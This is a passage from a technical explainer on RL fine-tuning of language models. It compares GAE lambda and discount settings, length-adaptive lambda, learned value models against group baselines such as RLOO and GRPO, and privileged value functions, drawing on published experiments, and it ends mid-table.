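GAE has two settings, the discount $\gamma$ and the parameter $\lambda$. Lowering either one makes the advantage estimates less noisy but can add bias. A $\gamma$ below 1 biases the gradient even if the value model is perfect, while a $\lambda$ below 1 adds bias only through the value model's errors. RLHF systems usually keep $\gamma$ at 1, and most of the disagreement is about $\lambda$.

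### What a discount does to a final score

Suppose the policy can end a response now for a score of 1, or write 100 more tokens for a score of 2. It should continue, but with $\gamma = 0.99$ the later score is worth only $0.99^{100} \times 2 \approx 0.73$ now, so training teaches the policy to stop. A perfect value function would not help, because it would predict the discounted return, which is 0.73.

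A discount also makes the arbitrary zero point of the scores matter. If both scores fall by 3, they still fit the human comparisons just as well. But stopping is now worth −2 and continuing is worth $0.99^{100} \times (-1) = -0.37$, so the policy learns to continue. Discounting favours finishing early when scores are mostly positive and putting off the end when they are mostly negative. At $\gamma = 1$, continuing is better by 1 point with or without the shift.

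Discounting also shifts the balance between the score and the KL penalty. At a token 300 tokens before the end, a discount of 0.99 shrinks the score to 5% but barely changes the penalties on the next few tokens. For that token, this is much like raising $\beta$ twentyfold.

According to Schulman and colleagues, a discount causes little error if an action stops affecting the rewards after about $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps. A walking robot may roughly meet this condition, since a bad step soon affects its speed or balance. The condition fails for a token in RLHF, because the token affects the score only at the end of the response. Stiennon and colleagues set $\gamma = 1$ for their summaries, which the reward model scored only as a whole.

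### Where λ = 0.95 came from

The usual range for $\lambda$ goes back to robot-control experiments in 2015, in which Schulman and colleagues varied $\gamma$ and $\lambda$ and kept the rest of the algorithm fixed. On the simplest task, balancing a pole on a moving cart, the best settings were $\gamma$ between 0.96 and 0.99 and $\lambda$ between 0.92 and 0.99. Each batch had 20 attempts of up to 1,000 steps, and the results were averaged over 21 random seeds.

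In a harder task, a simulated humanoid with ten powered joints learned to run. Its reward at every step was its forward speed plus a small constant, minus penalties for effort and impact. Over nine seeds, the best results came with $\gamma$ between 0.99 and 0.995 and $\lambda$ between 0.96 and 0.99.

The comparison on the other two tasks was more limited, with five seeds and $\gamma$ fixed at 0.995. A four-legged robot learned best with a value function and $\lambda = 0.96$. When the humanoid had to stand up from the floor, a value function always helped, but $\lambda = 0.96$ and $\lambda = 1$ did about equally well. The paper concludes that values of $\lambda$ between 0.9 and 0.99 usually work best. It does not single out 0.95, which is slightly below the best range for the running humanoid.

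Stiennon and colleagues used $\lambda = 0.95$ with PPO in 2020, and it became a common default for language models. Residuals more than about $1/(1-\gamma\lambda)$ steps ahead have little weight in the advantage estimate, which gives a horizon of 20 tokens when $\lambda = 0.95$ and $\gamma = 1$. The best settings for the running humanoid give a similar horizon of 20 to 67 steps, or 0.2 to 0.7 seconds of simulated time.

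But the rewards within those horizons are very different. The robot received a real reward at every step, so even a short horizon contained evidence about how well it was running. Twenty tokens in the middle of a response bring only small KL penalties, or no reward at all if the only reward comes from a checker at the end. The advantage for those tokens therefore consists almost entirely of changes in the value model's predictions. This was a mild problem in the TL;DR work, which aimed for summaries of fewer than 48 tokens, but a 20-token horizon covers only 0.4% of a 5,000-token chain of thought.

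### How the final reward fades with distance

When the only reward comes at the end, it enters the advantages through the last token's TD residual. At $\gamma = 1$, a token with $n$ tokens after it gives that residual a weight of $\lambda^n$:

| λ | 50 tokens later | 200 tokens later | 1,000 tokens later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.005 | 7 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 2 × 10⁻⁴⁶ |
| 0.95 | 0.08 | 4 × 10⁻⁵ | 5 × 10⁻²³ |
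| 0.99 | 0.61 | 0.13 | 4 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 0.999 | 0.95 | 0.82 | 0.37 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

These tiny weights do no harm if the value model is accurate. Suppose the policy has a 50% chance of solving a problem, and its next token starts a check that raises the chance to 70%. The reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. An accurate value model raises its prediction from 0.5 to 0.7 immediately, so the token's own residual is 0.2, which is its true advantage. The later residuals average zero, so their weights don't change the average advantage estimate.

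Suppose the value model wrongly lowers its prediction to 0.45 when the check begins and keeps it there until the end. The token's own residual is −0.05. The final residual averages $0.7 - 0.45 = 0.25$, which would correct the mistake if it reached the token at full weight. The table gives the token's average advantage.

| λ | Accurate value model | Inaccurate, 50 tokens from the end | Inaccurate, 1,000 tokens from the end |
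|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.20 | −0.03 | −0.05 |
| 0.99 | 0.20 | 0.10 | −0.05 |
| 0.999 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.04 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

At $\lambda = 0.95$, the average advantage estimate has the right sign only if the check starts within about 31 tokens of the end. At $\lambda = 0.99$, the limit is about 160 tokens. If the check starts earlier, the policy learns not to check its work, and more samples only make it learn this more reliably. At $\lambda = 1$ the average estimate is always right, but a single estimate is very noisy because the reward after the check has a standard deviation of 0.46, more than twice the advantage.

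### Why an arbitrary value function adds bias

The last example contradicts Yuan and colleagues' claim that the policy can use an arbitrary value function at any $\lambda$ without additional bias. As we saw earlier, their derivation removes only the baseline and leaves the predictions for later states in the advantage.

We can test the claim with a value function that predicts 0 everywhere. If the only reward comes at the end, the average gradient for a token with 100 tokens after it is $\lambda^{100}$ times the true gradient, or 0.6% of it at $\lambda = 0.95$. The average is correct for every token only at $\lambda = 1$, whereas with the true value function it is correct at any $\lambda$. Schulman and colleagues had already pointed out in 2015 that below $\lambda = 1$, the gradient is guaranteed to be unbiased only with the true value function.

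### Two λ sweeps with different results

Two experiments on language models gave conflicting results on whether $\lambda = 1$ is the best setting or a poor one. *Back to Basics* trained a dialogue model with PPO on Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset, a collection of human preferences between chatbot answers. It compared $\lambda$ values of 0, 0.5, 0.95 and 1. The training reward was highest at $\lambda = 1$ and fell with each lower value.

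The paper attributes this to the policy's strong starting point. After the first token of a response, the supervised model put about 60% of its probability on the single most likely token and over 90% on the top 16. Sampling from such a policy adds little noise, so reducing that noise does not justify the bias it would introduce.

Yuan and colleagues varied only the policy's $\lambda$ in VC-PPO, their method for long mathematical reasoning. The value model always started from value pretraining and trained on full returns.

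| Test | λ = 0.9 | λ = 0.95 | λ = 0.99 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME, one attempt | 34.3 | 41.3 | 41.9 | 29.4 |
| AIME, 32 attempts | 70.0 | 73.3 | 76.7 | 66.7 |
| GPQA | 48.1 | 48.7 | 48.3 | 46.9 |
| Codeforces | 11.7 | 12.8 | 11.4 | 8.4 |

The setting that did best in the dialogue experiment came last on all four measures. Neither 0.95 nor 0.99 was clearly better, since 0.99 scored slightly higher on AIME and 0.95 scored higher on the other two tests. Each setting has only one result, so we can't tell how much repeated runs would vary. The 12-point gap on AIME between 0.95 and 1 is harder to attribute to chance, especially since the results on the other tests differ in the same direction.

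The two experiments differ in almost everything that could affect the choice:

| | *Back to Basics* | Yuan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Task | dialogue | competition mathematics |
| Policy | LLaMA, 7 billion parameters | Qwen2.5, 32 billion parameters |
| Reward | learned reward model and KL penalty | answer checker, no KL penalty |
| Length | tens of tokens | context of about 8,000 tokens |
| Value model's start | not stated | pretrained on the starting policy's returns |
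| Value targets | full returns at λ = 1, not stated for lower λ | full returns at every λ |
| Measure | training reward | test accuracy |

The sweeps also cover different values. They share only 0.95 and 1, and the dialogue sweep has nothing in between, so it does not rule out that 0.99 would have matched or beaten 1 there.

### What could reconcile them

The most important difference between the dialogue and mathematics runs is probably how they trained the value model. Standard PPO code uses one $\lambda$ for both the advantages and the value targets. If the dialogue runs did this, lowering $\lambda$ made the policy rely more on the value model and also trained the value model more on its own old predictions. The mathematics runs avoided the second effect and started with a better value model.

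The value model in those runs must have learned something useful about individual steps. At $\lambda = 0.95$, the final reward has a weight above 1% for only about the last 90 tokens. The training signal for earlier tokens in a long response came almost entirely from changes in the value predictions, yet the policy did much better than it did with the actual rewards at $\lambda = 1$.

The small test by Qi and colleagues supports this explanation within a single setting. A policy $\lambda$ of 0.99 was unstable with their initial value model but worked well with the improved one, on the same task and from the same starting policy.

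Response length also matters, because a lower $\lambda$ removes far more noise from a long response than from a short one. With a perfect value function and a single final reward, the squared advantages along a response add up, on average, to the variance of the reward. If the reward is 1 or −1 with equal probability, that variance is 1 for any response length. In a longer response it is spread over more tokens, so each token's advantage is smaller. The table assumes that all advantages in a response are about the same size, and shows how much noise later tokens add to the first token's estimate.

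| Response length | Typical advantage | Noise at λ = 1 | Noise at λ = 0.99 | Noise at λ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 tokens | 0.16 | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.48 |
| 5,000 tokens | 0.014 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.04 |

Lowering $\lambda$ from 1 to 0.95 halves the noise in the short response but divides it by 23 in the long one. A dialogue model therefore gains little from a lower $\lambda$ and can easily lose more through bias, while a reasoning model can gain much more if its value model is good enough. Real advantages are uneven, because a few tokens decide the outcome and most hardly affect it, but the noise still accumulates over the response.

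When $\lambda$ is below 1, low value predictions create a bias towards stopping early, which may also have contributed to the dialogue result. In *Back to Basics*, responses after training averaged 16.5 tokens with ordinary PPO and 39.1 with a version that used $\lambda = 1$ and no clipping. Removing clipping made no meaningful difference to the reward in a separate test. The stopping bias would produce shorter responses, but the paper does not test this explanation or state which $\lambda$ its ordinary PPO runs used.

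### Making λ depend on response length

A single batch can contain short and long responses, so no fixed $\lambda$ suits all of them. Schulman and colleagues suggested adjusting $\gamma$ and $\lambda$ automatically in future work. *VAPO* (Yue, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), a later ByteDance paper on reasoning models, introduced a simple rule called length-adaptive GAE.

The weights that GAE gives to successive residuals are $1, \lambda, \lambda^2$ and so on. In a long response they add up to about $1/(1-\lambda)$, which is also the horizon in tokens. The rule makes this horizon a fixed multiple $\alpha$ of the response length $L$:

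$$\frac{1}{1-\lambda} = \alpha L \qquad\Longrightarrow\qquad \lambda = 1 - \frac{1}{\alpha L}$$

The first token's weight on the final residual is then almost the same at every length. For small $x$, $\ln(1-x)$ is close to $-x$, so

$$\lambda^{L-1} \approx \left(1 - \frac{1}{\alpha L}\right)^{L} = \exp\left(L \ln\left(1 - \frac{1}{\alpha L}\right)\right) \approx e^{-1/\alpha}$$

*VAPO* uses $\alpha = 0.05$, and Qi and colleagues use 0.4. The table gives the resulting $\lambda$, followed by the first token's weight on the final residual.

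| Response length | Fixed λ = 0.95 | Fixed λ = 0.99 | α = 0.05 | α = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.006 | 0.37 | λ = 0.8, weight 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ | λ = 0.975, weight 0.08 |
| 1,000 | 6 × 10⁻²³ | 4 × 10⁻⁵ | λ = 0.98, weight 2 × 10⁻⁹ | λ = 0.9975, weight 0.08 |
| 10,000 | below 10⁻²⁰⁰ | 2 × 10⁻⁴⁴ | λ = 0.998, weight 2 × 10⁻⁹ | λ = 0.99975, weight 0.08 |

A weight can be nearly constant and still be too small to be useful. *VAPO* motivates the rule by pointing out that $0.95^{100}$ is about 0.006, effectively zero. Yet with $\alpha = 0.05$, the final reward's weight at the first token is only about two billionths. Its weight is substantial only near the end of the response: 37% for a token 5% of the response length from the end, 14% at 10% and almost nothing at the halfway point. With $\alpha = 0.4$, its weight at the halfway point is still 29%.

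Removing the rule from VAPO lowered the AIME 2024 score from 60 to 45. The first token's weight is negligible even with the rule, so it cannot explain the difference. The improvement may come from the wider horizon, which grows from 20 tokens to 500 in a 10,000-token response. This lets a token receive credit for effects that appear in the value model's estimates hundreds of tokens later.

At $\alpha = 0.05$, the rule gives a $\lambda$ below 0.95 for responses of fewer than 400 tokens, and a negative $\lambda$ for those of fewer than 20. This fits the paper's argument that noise is the main problem for short responses, but not the dialogue experiment, where short responses did best at $\lambda = 1$. For ordinary RLHF on short answers, the rule would need a larger $\alpha$ or a minimum value for $\lambda$.

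The rule can also add bias when the value model is perfect, because the final length depends on tokens that the policy has not yet sampled. Suppose a token leads to a state with a true value of 0.5, and another token 20 tokens later decides the outcome. The response then either succeeds and ends at 100 tokens or fails and ends at 1,000. The residual at the deciding token is 0.5 or −0.5 with equal probability, so its average contribution to the first token's advantage should be zero. With $\alpha = 0.05$, however, its weight in that advantage is $0.8^{20} = 0.01$ in the short response and $0.98^{20} = 0.67$ in the long one. The average contribution is therefore −0.16, which wrongly penalises the first token. With $\alpha = 0.4$ it is −0.09. A fixed $\lambda$ does not cause this error, and the error disappears if length is unrelated to success.

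Qi and colleagues compared three settings for the policy on their set of 1,460 solvable problems, with full-return value targets throughout:

| Policy setting | Training reward | Accuracy on AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed λ = 0.99 | rose fastest | clear decline after an early peak |
| λ = 1 | rose more slowly | no such decline |
| Length-adaptive, α = 0.4 | rose faster than with λ = 1 | less overfitting than with λ = 0.99 |

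They chose the length-adaptive version as the best compromise. The test was designed to push a small model to nearly full reward on a small set of problems, which makes overfitting a particular danger. The faster learning at 0.99 might be an advantage on a larger problem set, but their larger experiments do not test this because every run with a value model uses length-adaptive GAE.

The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of adapting $\lambda$ to length from the effect of raising it. With $\alpha = 0.4$, every response longer than 250 tokens gets a $\lambda$ above 0.99, and one of 5,000 tokens gets 0.9995. A fixed $\lambda$ of 0.9995 might have done just as well. The VAPO result is slightly stronger evidence for adaptation, because raising a fixed $\lambda$ from 0.95 to 0.99 in Yuan and colleagues' experiments gained less than one point on AIME, far short of VAPO's 15. But VAPO also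 changed the policy loss, the clipping range and the sampling, and these changes may have made it more sensitive to $\lambda$. Testing a range of fixed values between 0.99 and 1 against the adaptive rule on the same problems would separate the two effects.

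## Whether a learned value model is worth its cost

Many developers avoid the difficulties of training a value model by not using one. Instead, they sample several responses to each prompt and use the average reward of those responses as the baseline. In 2024, this simpler approach did better than PPO with a value model in several comparisons. With improved training methods, value models have since matched or beaten it on mathematics problems, but the margins vary a lot between studies.

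### Memory and computation

The value model is usually as large as the policy, and it needs its own weights, gradients and optimiser statistics. Kazemnejad and colleagues put the memory for these at 112 GB for a 7-billion-parameter model, or 16 bytes per parameter. Training a value model therefore roughly doubles the GPU memory needed.

The value model also processes every response twice, once to make its predictions and again during its own update. How much this adds to the total depends on how much of each training step's computation goes to generating text. Suppose that, without a value model, generation takes 70% of the computation and policy training takes 30%. If the value model doubles the training part, as Besta and colleagues estimate, the whole step takes 1.3 times as much computation. A method without a value model could use the difference to generate and train on 30% more responses.

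A value model also takes more engineering work. It needs its own learning rate, starting point and training targets, and a poor choice of any of these can ruin a training run. *Le Critique* gives this extra infrastructure as one reason value models became hard to justify once simpler methods worked well.

### Baselines from other responses

Suppose the policy samples $N$ responses to a prompt, with total rewards $R_1, \dots, R_N$. RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out) dates from 2019, and *Back to Basics* applied it to RLHF. It compares each response with the mean of the others:

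$$\hat{A}_i^{\text{RLOO}} = R_i - \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j \neq i} R_j$$

GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) comes from DeepSeek's 2024 work on mathematical reasoning. It subtracts the mean of the whole group, $\bar{R}$, and divides by the group's standard deviation, $\sigma_R$. Dr. GRPO, a 2025 variant, leaves out the division:

$$\hat{A}_i^{\text{GRPO}} = \frac{R_i - \bar{R}}{\sigma_R}, \qquad \hat{A}_i^{\text{Dr. GRPO}} = R_i - \bar{R}$$

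The table gives the advantages for four responses to one prompt, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. In each cell, the first number is for a correct response and the second for a wrong one.

| Correct responses | RLOO | Dr. GRPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 4 | 1.00 and −0.33 | 0.75 and −0.25 | 1.73 and −0.58 |
| 2 of 4 | 0.67 and −0.67 | 0.50 and −0.50 | 1.00 and −1.00 |
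| 3 of 4 | 0.33 and −1.00 | 0.25 and −0.75 | 0.58 and −1.73 |

With four responses per prompt, the Dr. GRPO advantages are three quarters of the RLOO ones. With $N$ responses, the factor is $(N-1)/N$, as *Le Critique* points out. Including a response's own reward in the baseline therefore only shrinks the update by this factor, which a higher learning rate can offset.

Dividing by the standard deviation has a larger effect. It gives every group the same sum of squared advantages, however much its rewards vary. The division therefore gives more weight to prompts that the policy almost always solves or almost always fails. With 16 responses and one correct answer, the correct response has an advantage of 0.94 in Dr. GRPO and 3.87 in GRPO. If all the responses in a group earn the same reward, their advantages are zero in all three methods, and the policy learns nothing from them.

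A group of moderate size already gives a good estimate of how hard a prompt is. If the rewards for a prompt have variance $\sigma^2$, the RLOO advantage has variance

$$\sigma^2\left(1 + \frac{1}{N-1}\right)$$

The extra term is the noise in the baseline. It doubles the variance with two responses per prompt, but adds only 33% with four and 7% with 16. A value model that only predicts a prompt's difficulty can therefore do little better than the baseline from a group of 16. To do much better, it has to predict which partial responses are likely to earn a high reward.

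### What a shared advantage gives up

All three methods give every token in a response the same advantage. In the earlier four-token example, the value model predicted 0.5, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.7 before the four tokens. Suppose the answer is correct and the group's average reward is 0.5. The three approaches then give these advantages:

| Token | Group baseline | Value model, λ = 1 | Value model, λ = 0 |
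|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | −0.2 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The group baseline reinforces the second token as strongly as the third, although the value model predicts that the second token made success less likely. The average gradient is still correct because a bad token also appears in responses that fail, but learning which tokens are bad takes more responses.

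Each prompt also needs several responses, but the total amount of text doesn't have to increase if the system uses fewer prompts. A batch of 1,024 responses can cover 1,024 prompts with one response each, or 64 prompts with 16 each. However, training cannot use any response in a group until the slowest one has finished. If generation and training run at the same time, the finished responses get out of date while they wait.

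### The 2024 comparison on human preferences

*Back to Basics* compared several methods on summarisation and dialogue, using reward models trained on human comparisons. GPT-4 judged each policy's responses against the reference summaries or, for dialogue, the preferred answers in the dataset. The table gives the percentage of these comparisons that each policy won.

| Method | Baseline | TL;DR, Pythia | Dialogue, Pythia | Dialogue, Llama |
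|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO, 4 responses | mean of the other three | 77.9 | 43.7 | 64.1 |
| RLOO, 2 responses | the other response | 74.2 | 47.6 | 62.2 |
| REINFORCE | moving average of rewards | 70.7 | 37.9 | 55.3 |
| Policy gradient with full returns | learned value model | 70.4 | 36.4 | 52.3 |
| PPO | learned value model | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 |

RLOO beat PPO by a wide margin, which helped to make the case against value models, but much of PPO's deficit on the Llama dialogue task came from how it used its value model. The method in the fourth row also learns a value model, but it uses full returns, equivalent to $\lambda = 1$, and no clipping. Those changes alone raised the win rate on that task from 32.0 to 52.3.

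Even so, the learned value model performed no better than a moving average, which needs no extra network. The experiment provides no evidence that predicting a value for each token helped with short answers.

The comparison between RLOO and PPO also favours RLOO in one respect, because RLOO with four responses per prompt probably trained on four times as many responses as PPO. The paper says that two responses per prompt use half as many samples as four over the same number of steps. The comparison between REINFORCE and PPO does not have this problem, and REINFORCE outperformed PPO on all three tasks.

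### VinePPO

VinePPO keeps the idea of valuing partial responses but replaces the value model with fresh samples. To estimate the value before a reasoning step, the system gives the partial response back to the policy and samples $K$ continuations, usually nine. The value estimate is their average reward:

$$\hat{V}(s) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} R_k$$

The advantage of a step is the estimated value after it minus the estimated value before it, and every token in the step gets that advantage. The gradient is unbiased for any $K$, because each average equals the true value in expectation. A larger $K$ reduces the noise.

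Kazemnejad and colleagues tested this on grade-school and competition mathematics, with models of 1.1 and 7 billion parameters. VinePPO was more accurate than PPO, GRPO and RLOO in all four combinations of model and dataset. Each method trained on 64 responses per question, not counting VinePPO's continuations. A ten-step solution needs 90 continuations at $K = 9$. Even so, on competition problems VinePPO reached PPO's best accuracy in a third of the time with the smaller model and two thirds with the larger one.

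The paper also measured the accuracy of PPO's value model. It used the average reward of 256 continuations, which has a standard error of at most 0.03, as the true value of a partial solution, and counted a prediction as correct if it was within 0.05 of that value. The value model's accuracy started low and rose to 65%, while VinePPO's estimates were correct 70–90% of the time.

VinePPO's accuracy on this measure depends on the state's true value. Nine continuations can give an average of 4/9 or 5/9 but nothing in between, so if the true value is exactly 0.5, every possible estimate is more than 0.05 away and counts as wrong. VinePPO's high score must therefore come mostly from states where success or failure is nearly certain.

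The value model did worse on a second test, which was to pick the best of five possible next steps. For most of training it was barely more accurate than guessing, which would be right 20% of the time. Yet its explained variance was between 0.7 and 0.9, which would normally suggest a good fit. Both results could occur if the value model had mostly learned which problems were easy. Its errors also grew as the solution progressed, which Kazemnejad and colleagues attribute to memorisation. The opening steps resemble those seen in training, while later ones vary more.

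Sampling continuations has become less attractive as responses have grown longer. A 10,000-token chain of thought may contain hundreds of steps, and each would need its own set of continuations. Value models have also improved, although ranking possible next steps is still hard for them.

### Long reasoning with VC-PPO and VAPO

The first strong results for value models in long reasoning came from VC-PPO in 2025, which combined value pretraining with full-return value targets. Yuan and colleagues compared it with GRPO on the same 32-billion-parameter model, with a context of about 16,000 tokens:

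| Method | AIME, one attempt | AIME, 32 attempts | GPQA | Codeforces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 38.9 | 70.0 | 49.4 | 12.6 |
| VC-PPO | 48.8 | 73.3 | 48.8 | 12.8 |

The lead of almost 10 points on single attempts at AIME did not extend to science questions or programming, where the methods were about equal. This might be because most of the training problems were mathematical. With a context of about 8,000 tokens, the AIME scores were closer, at 41.9 and 35.8.

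GRPO's score of 38.9 is low for this model. DeepSeek reported 47 for a version of the same model trained with GRPO, and the group method DAPO reached 50. The training data and other settings differed between these runs, so the scores do not show that DAPO is better than VC-PPO. But the scores of group methods on this one base model differed by 11 points, which is more than the gap between VC-PPO and the GRPO run it was compared with.

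*VAPO* made further changes to VC-PPO and reached 60 on AIME 2024. The table shows the effect of removing each change while keeping the rest.

| Version | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|
| Full VAPO | 60 |
| One response per prompt instead of 16 | 55 |
| No imitation loss on correct responses | 54 |
| Loss averaged over each response first | 53 |
| Same clipping limit in both directions | 46 |
| Fixed λ for the policy | 45 |
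| Same λ for policy and value targets | 33 |
| No value pretraining | 11 |
| Ordinary PPO | 5 |

The changes that make the value model accurate matter most. Without value pretraining, training collapsed almost as badly as in ordinary PPO, even though the value model still trained on full returns. This is clearer evidence for pretraining than in the original VC-PPO paper, which reports a notable drop without pretraining but no score. The drops in the table add up to 123 points, more than twice the total gain of 55 over ordinary PPO. The changes must therefore depend on each other, so the size of one drop does not measure that change's separate contribution.

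The paper compares VAPO's score of 60 with the 50 previously reported for DAPO. Two of VAPO's changes, the wider upper clipping limit and the equal weighting of tokens, come from DAPO. VAPO also adds an imitation loss that DAPO lacks, which trains the policy directly to repeat its correct responses. A method without a value model could use this loss too. Without it, VAPO's lead falls to 4 points, or about one problem on a 30-problem test. Three repeated runs of the full method all reached peak scores of 60 or 61, so luck in a single VAPO run is unlikely to explain the whole lead. But the paper did not test a version with only the value model removed, which would have measured the value model's contribution directly.

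VAPO also samples 16 responses per prompt. It scored 5 points lower when it sampled one response for each of 8,192 prompts, with the total number of responses unchanged. The paper attributes the gain from groups to the contrast between good and bad responses to the same prompt. Training may therefore benefit from groups even though a value model makes them unnecessary.

### One response per prompt against sixteen

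Qi and colleagues (2026) isolated the choice of advantage estimate more carefully when they compared Best Practice Critic Optimization (BPCO) with a group method, Dr. GRPO. Both methods used the same clipping rule and the same number of responses per training step. Dr. GRPO used 16 responses per prompt, while BPCO used one, with bounded value predictions, full-return targets, unwhitened advantages and a $\lambda$ that depended on response length.

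| Training problems | Policy | BPCO compared with the group method |
|---|---|---|
| 40,300 in mathematics | 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model | higher training reward and AIME 2025 accuracy |
| about 17,000 in mathematics | Qwen3-30B-A3B | higher AIME 2025 accuracy |
| about 17,000 in mathematics | Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base | about equal |
| open-ended tasks with a grading rubric | Qwen3-4B-Base | faster learning, about equal at the end |

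BPCO won two of the four comparisons and tied the others by the end of training. The result depended on the details of the value model. An otherwise identical version with unbounded predictions and whitened advantages stopped improving on AIME after 100 steps with Qwen3-30B-A3B, and it finished slightly below the group method on the open-ended tasks.

The group method used only a sixteenth as many prompts in each step, so BPCO's lead could come partly from the variety of prompts, although VAPO's results suggest otherwise. A BPCO run with 16 responses per prompt would separate the effect of prompt variety from that of the value model, but every run with a value model used only one response per prompt.

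Qi and colleagues acknowledge that comparing methods at an equal number of responses doesn't account for the memory and computation that the value model adds. They also limit their claims to mathematics and rubric-based rewards.

### Value models that reason in text

An ordinary value model predicts a value in a single pass. *Bringing Value Models Back* (Shan, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) argues that this is too little computation to judge a partial solution. The paper's method, GenAC (Generative Actor-Critic), uses a language model that writes out its reasoning before it gives a value.

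The argument draws on complexity theory, which classifies problems by how much computation they need. A transformer of fixed depth performs a fixed number of sequential steps, however large its layers are. Some decision problems have value functions that are as hard to compute as anything solvable in polynomial time, and researchers widely believe that no fixed-depth transformer can solve all such problems in one pass. A transformer can overcome this limit by writing out intermediate steps.

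The theory covers specially constructed worst cases and doesn't show that partial solutions to mathematics problems are among them. A value model's input can also include the reasoning the policy has already written, which may contain much of the necessary work. Shan and colleagues themselves note that the theory assumes longer reasoning than is practical.

Their measurements give more direct support. They trained ordinary value models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to predict the returns of one fixed policy, with ten random seeds for each size. The larger models were no more accurate, and the results varied widely between seeds. The reasoning value models had lower error at every size, and their error fell as they grew.

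If size makes so little difference to an ordinary value model, it may not need to be as large as the policy. At 16 bytes per parameter, a value model with 0.6 billion parameters needs about 10 GB of memory, compared with 224 GB for one with 14 billion. But the policy was fixed in these tests, and a smaller value model might be worse at following a changing one.

GenAC splits the response into segments and predicts one value for each segment boundary. The value model receives the problem, the partial solution, the policy's size and its recent average reward, and ends its reasoning with a whole number from 0 to 10. The system divides this by 10 to get a predicted chance of success, $v$. Training then uses the reward

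$$1 - (R - v)^2$$

where $R$ is 1 if the policy eventually succeeds and 0 if it fails. If the true chance of success is $p$, the expected reward is highest at $v = p$, so the value model has no incentive to exaggerate. Rounding to the nearest tenth adds at most 0.0025 to the squared error.

Reasoning ability alone was not enough to estimate the value accurately. GPT-5, given the same instructions, had a mean squared error of 0.129, compared with 0.051 for the trained 8-billion-parameter value model. GPT-5 can judge whether a solution is sound, but the value also depends on how well this particular policy will continue it.

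The next table shows how often each type of value model picked the best of several possible next segments.

| Candidates | Guessing | Ordinary value model | Reasoning value model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 60.4% | 71.1% |
| 4 | 25% | 38.8% | 49.2% |
| 8 | 12.5% | 20.4% | 33.2% |

Both clearly did better than guessing, which the value model in the VinePPO experiments did not do for most of its training. The experiments used different policies, problems and candidate steps, so better training may not explain all of the improvement. The reasoning model still failed to identify the best of four segments half of the time.

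On problems like those in training, the ordinary value model had a mean squared error of 0.067 and the reasoning one 0.053. For a prompt with a 50% success rate, the average of the $N - 1$ other responses in a group has a mean squared error of $0.25/(N-1)$, which matches the ordinary model at about five responses per group and the reasoning model at about six. By this rough comparison, if the value models made errors of this size at the prompt, the average from a group of 16 would be a better baseline there. The value models could then do better only later in the response, where the prompt's average is often far from the value of the current state.

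#### Effect on the policy

Shan and colleagues then trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy with each method. The table gives the accuracy on two tests and the average over six.

| Method | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Average of six tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO | 24.79 | 21.25 | 49.93 |
| GRPO | 26.46 | 22.92 | 50.22 |
| VC-PPO | 25.83 | 21.67 | 50.39 |
| GenAC | 30.00 | 21.88 | 51.90 |

VC-PPO learned faster than the group methods at first but finished only 0.2 points above GRPO, and the two were also close in repeated runs. The policy was a quarter of the size of the original one, and the training data were different. Still, the researchers who ran this test did not develop VC-PPO, and their findings suggest that its 10-point lead over GRPO on AIME was not a general result.

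GenAC scored 1.5 points higher than VC-PPO on average. Almost nine tenths of that gain came from AIME 2024 and the 2023 American Mathematics Competitions problems, and the two methods differed by less than a point on each of the other four tests. GRPO did better than GenAC on AIME 2025. The repeated runs support a small but real difference in overall accuracy between GenAC and VC-PPO.

The gain also takes more computation, about 2.1 times as much per step as PPO. If PPO uses 1.3 times as much computation as a group method, as in the earlier example, GenAC uses about 2.7 times as much as the group method. Shan and colleagues answer that GenAC keeps improving after the other methods level off, so a longer run of a method that uses less computation per step might not catch up. They leave finding the best balance of computation and accuracy to later work.

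### Giving the value model extra information

The system discards the value model after training, so the value model can use information that the policy will never have. *Le Critique* calls this a privileged value function. Call the extra information $z$. The baseline then depends on both the state and $z$, and its average contribution to the gradient is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[b(s_t, z)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t) \,\big|\, s_t\big] = \sum_z P(z \mid s_t)\, b(s_t, z) \sum_v \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(v \mid s_t) = 0$$

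The first step is valid if $z$ is independent of the next token given the state. The probability of $z$ is then the same for every possible token, so it can move outside the inner sum. A reference answer meets this condition because it was fixed before the policy wrote anything. A grading rubric also meets it, as do other independently sampled responses to the prompt and their rewards.

The value model's input must not depend on the token that the policy chose, which rules out later tokens of the same response, its final reward and any feedback on it. Given a comment such as "the second step is wrong", the value model would lower its prediction for that step, so the step would be penalised less.

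As with any imperfect value model, this guarantee holds only at $\lambda = 1$.

*Le Critique* shows that a perfect predictor never does worse with more information:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(R - \mathbb{E}[R \mid s_t, z])^2\big] \le \mathbb{E}\big[(R - \mathbb{E}[R \mid s_t])^2\big]$$

However, the two sides are equal when $z$ is a reference answer or other responses. The prompt already determines the reference answer. Other responses show how capable the policy is, but a perfect predictor for that policy would already account for this. The extra information can therefore only help by making the value easier to compute. The inequality can be strict if $z$ reveals something hidden, such as an opponent's cards in a game.

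#### Experiments with extra information

*Le Critique* compared three baselines: a group mean, an ordinary value model and a value model with extra information. The experiments used a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy and $\lambda = 1$, so the extra information could affect the policy only through the baseline.

| Task | Extra information | Result |
|---|---|---|
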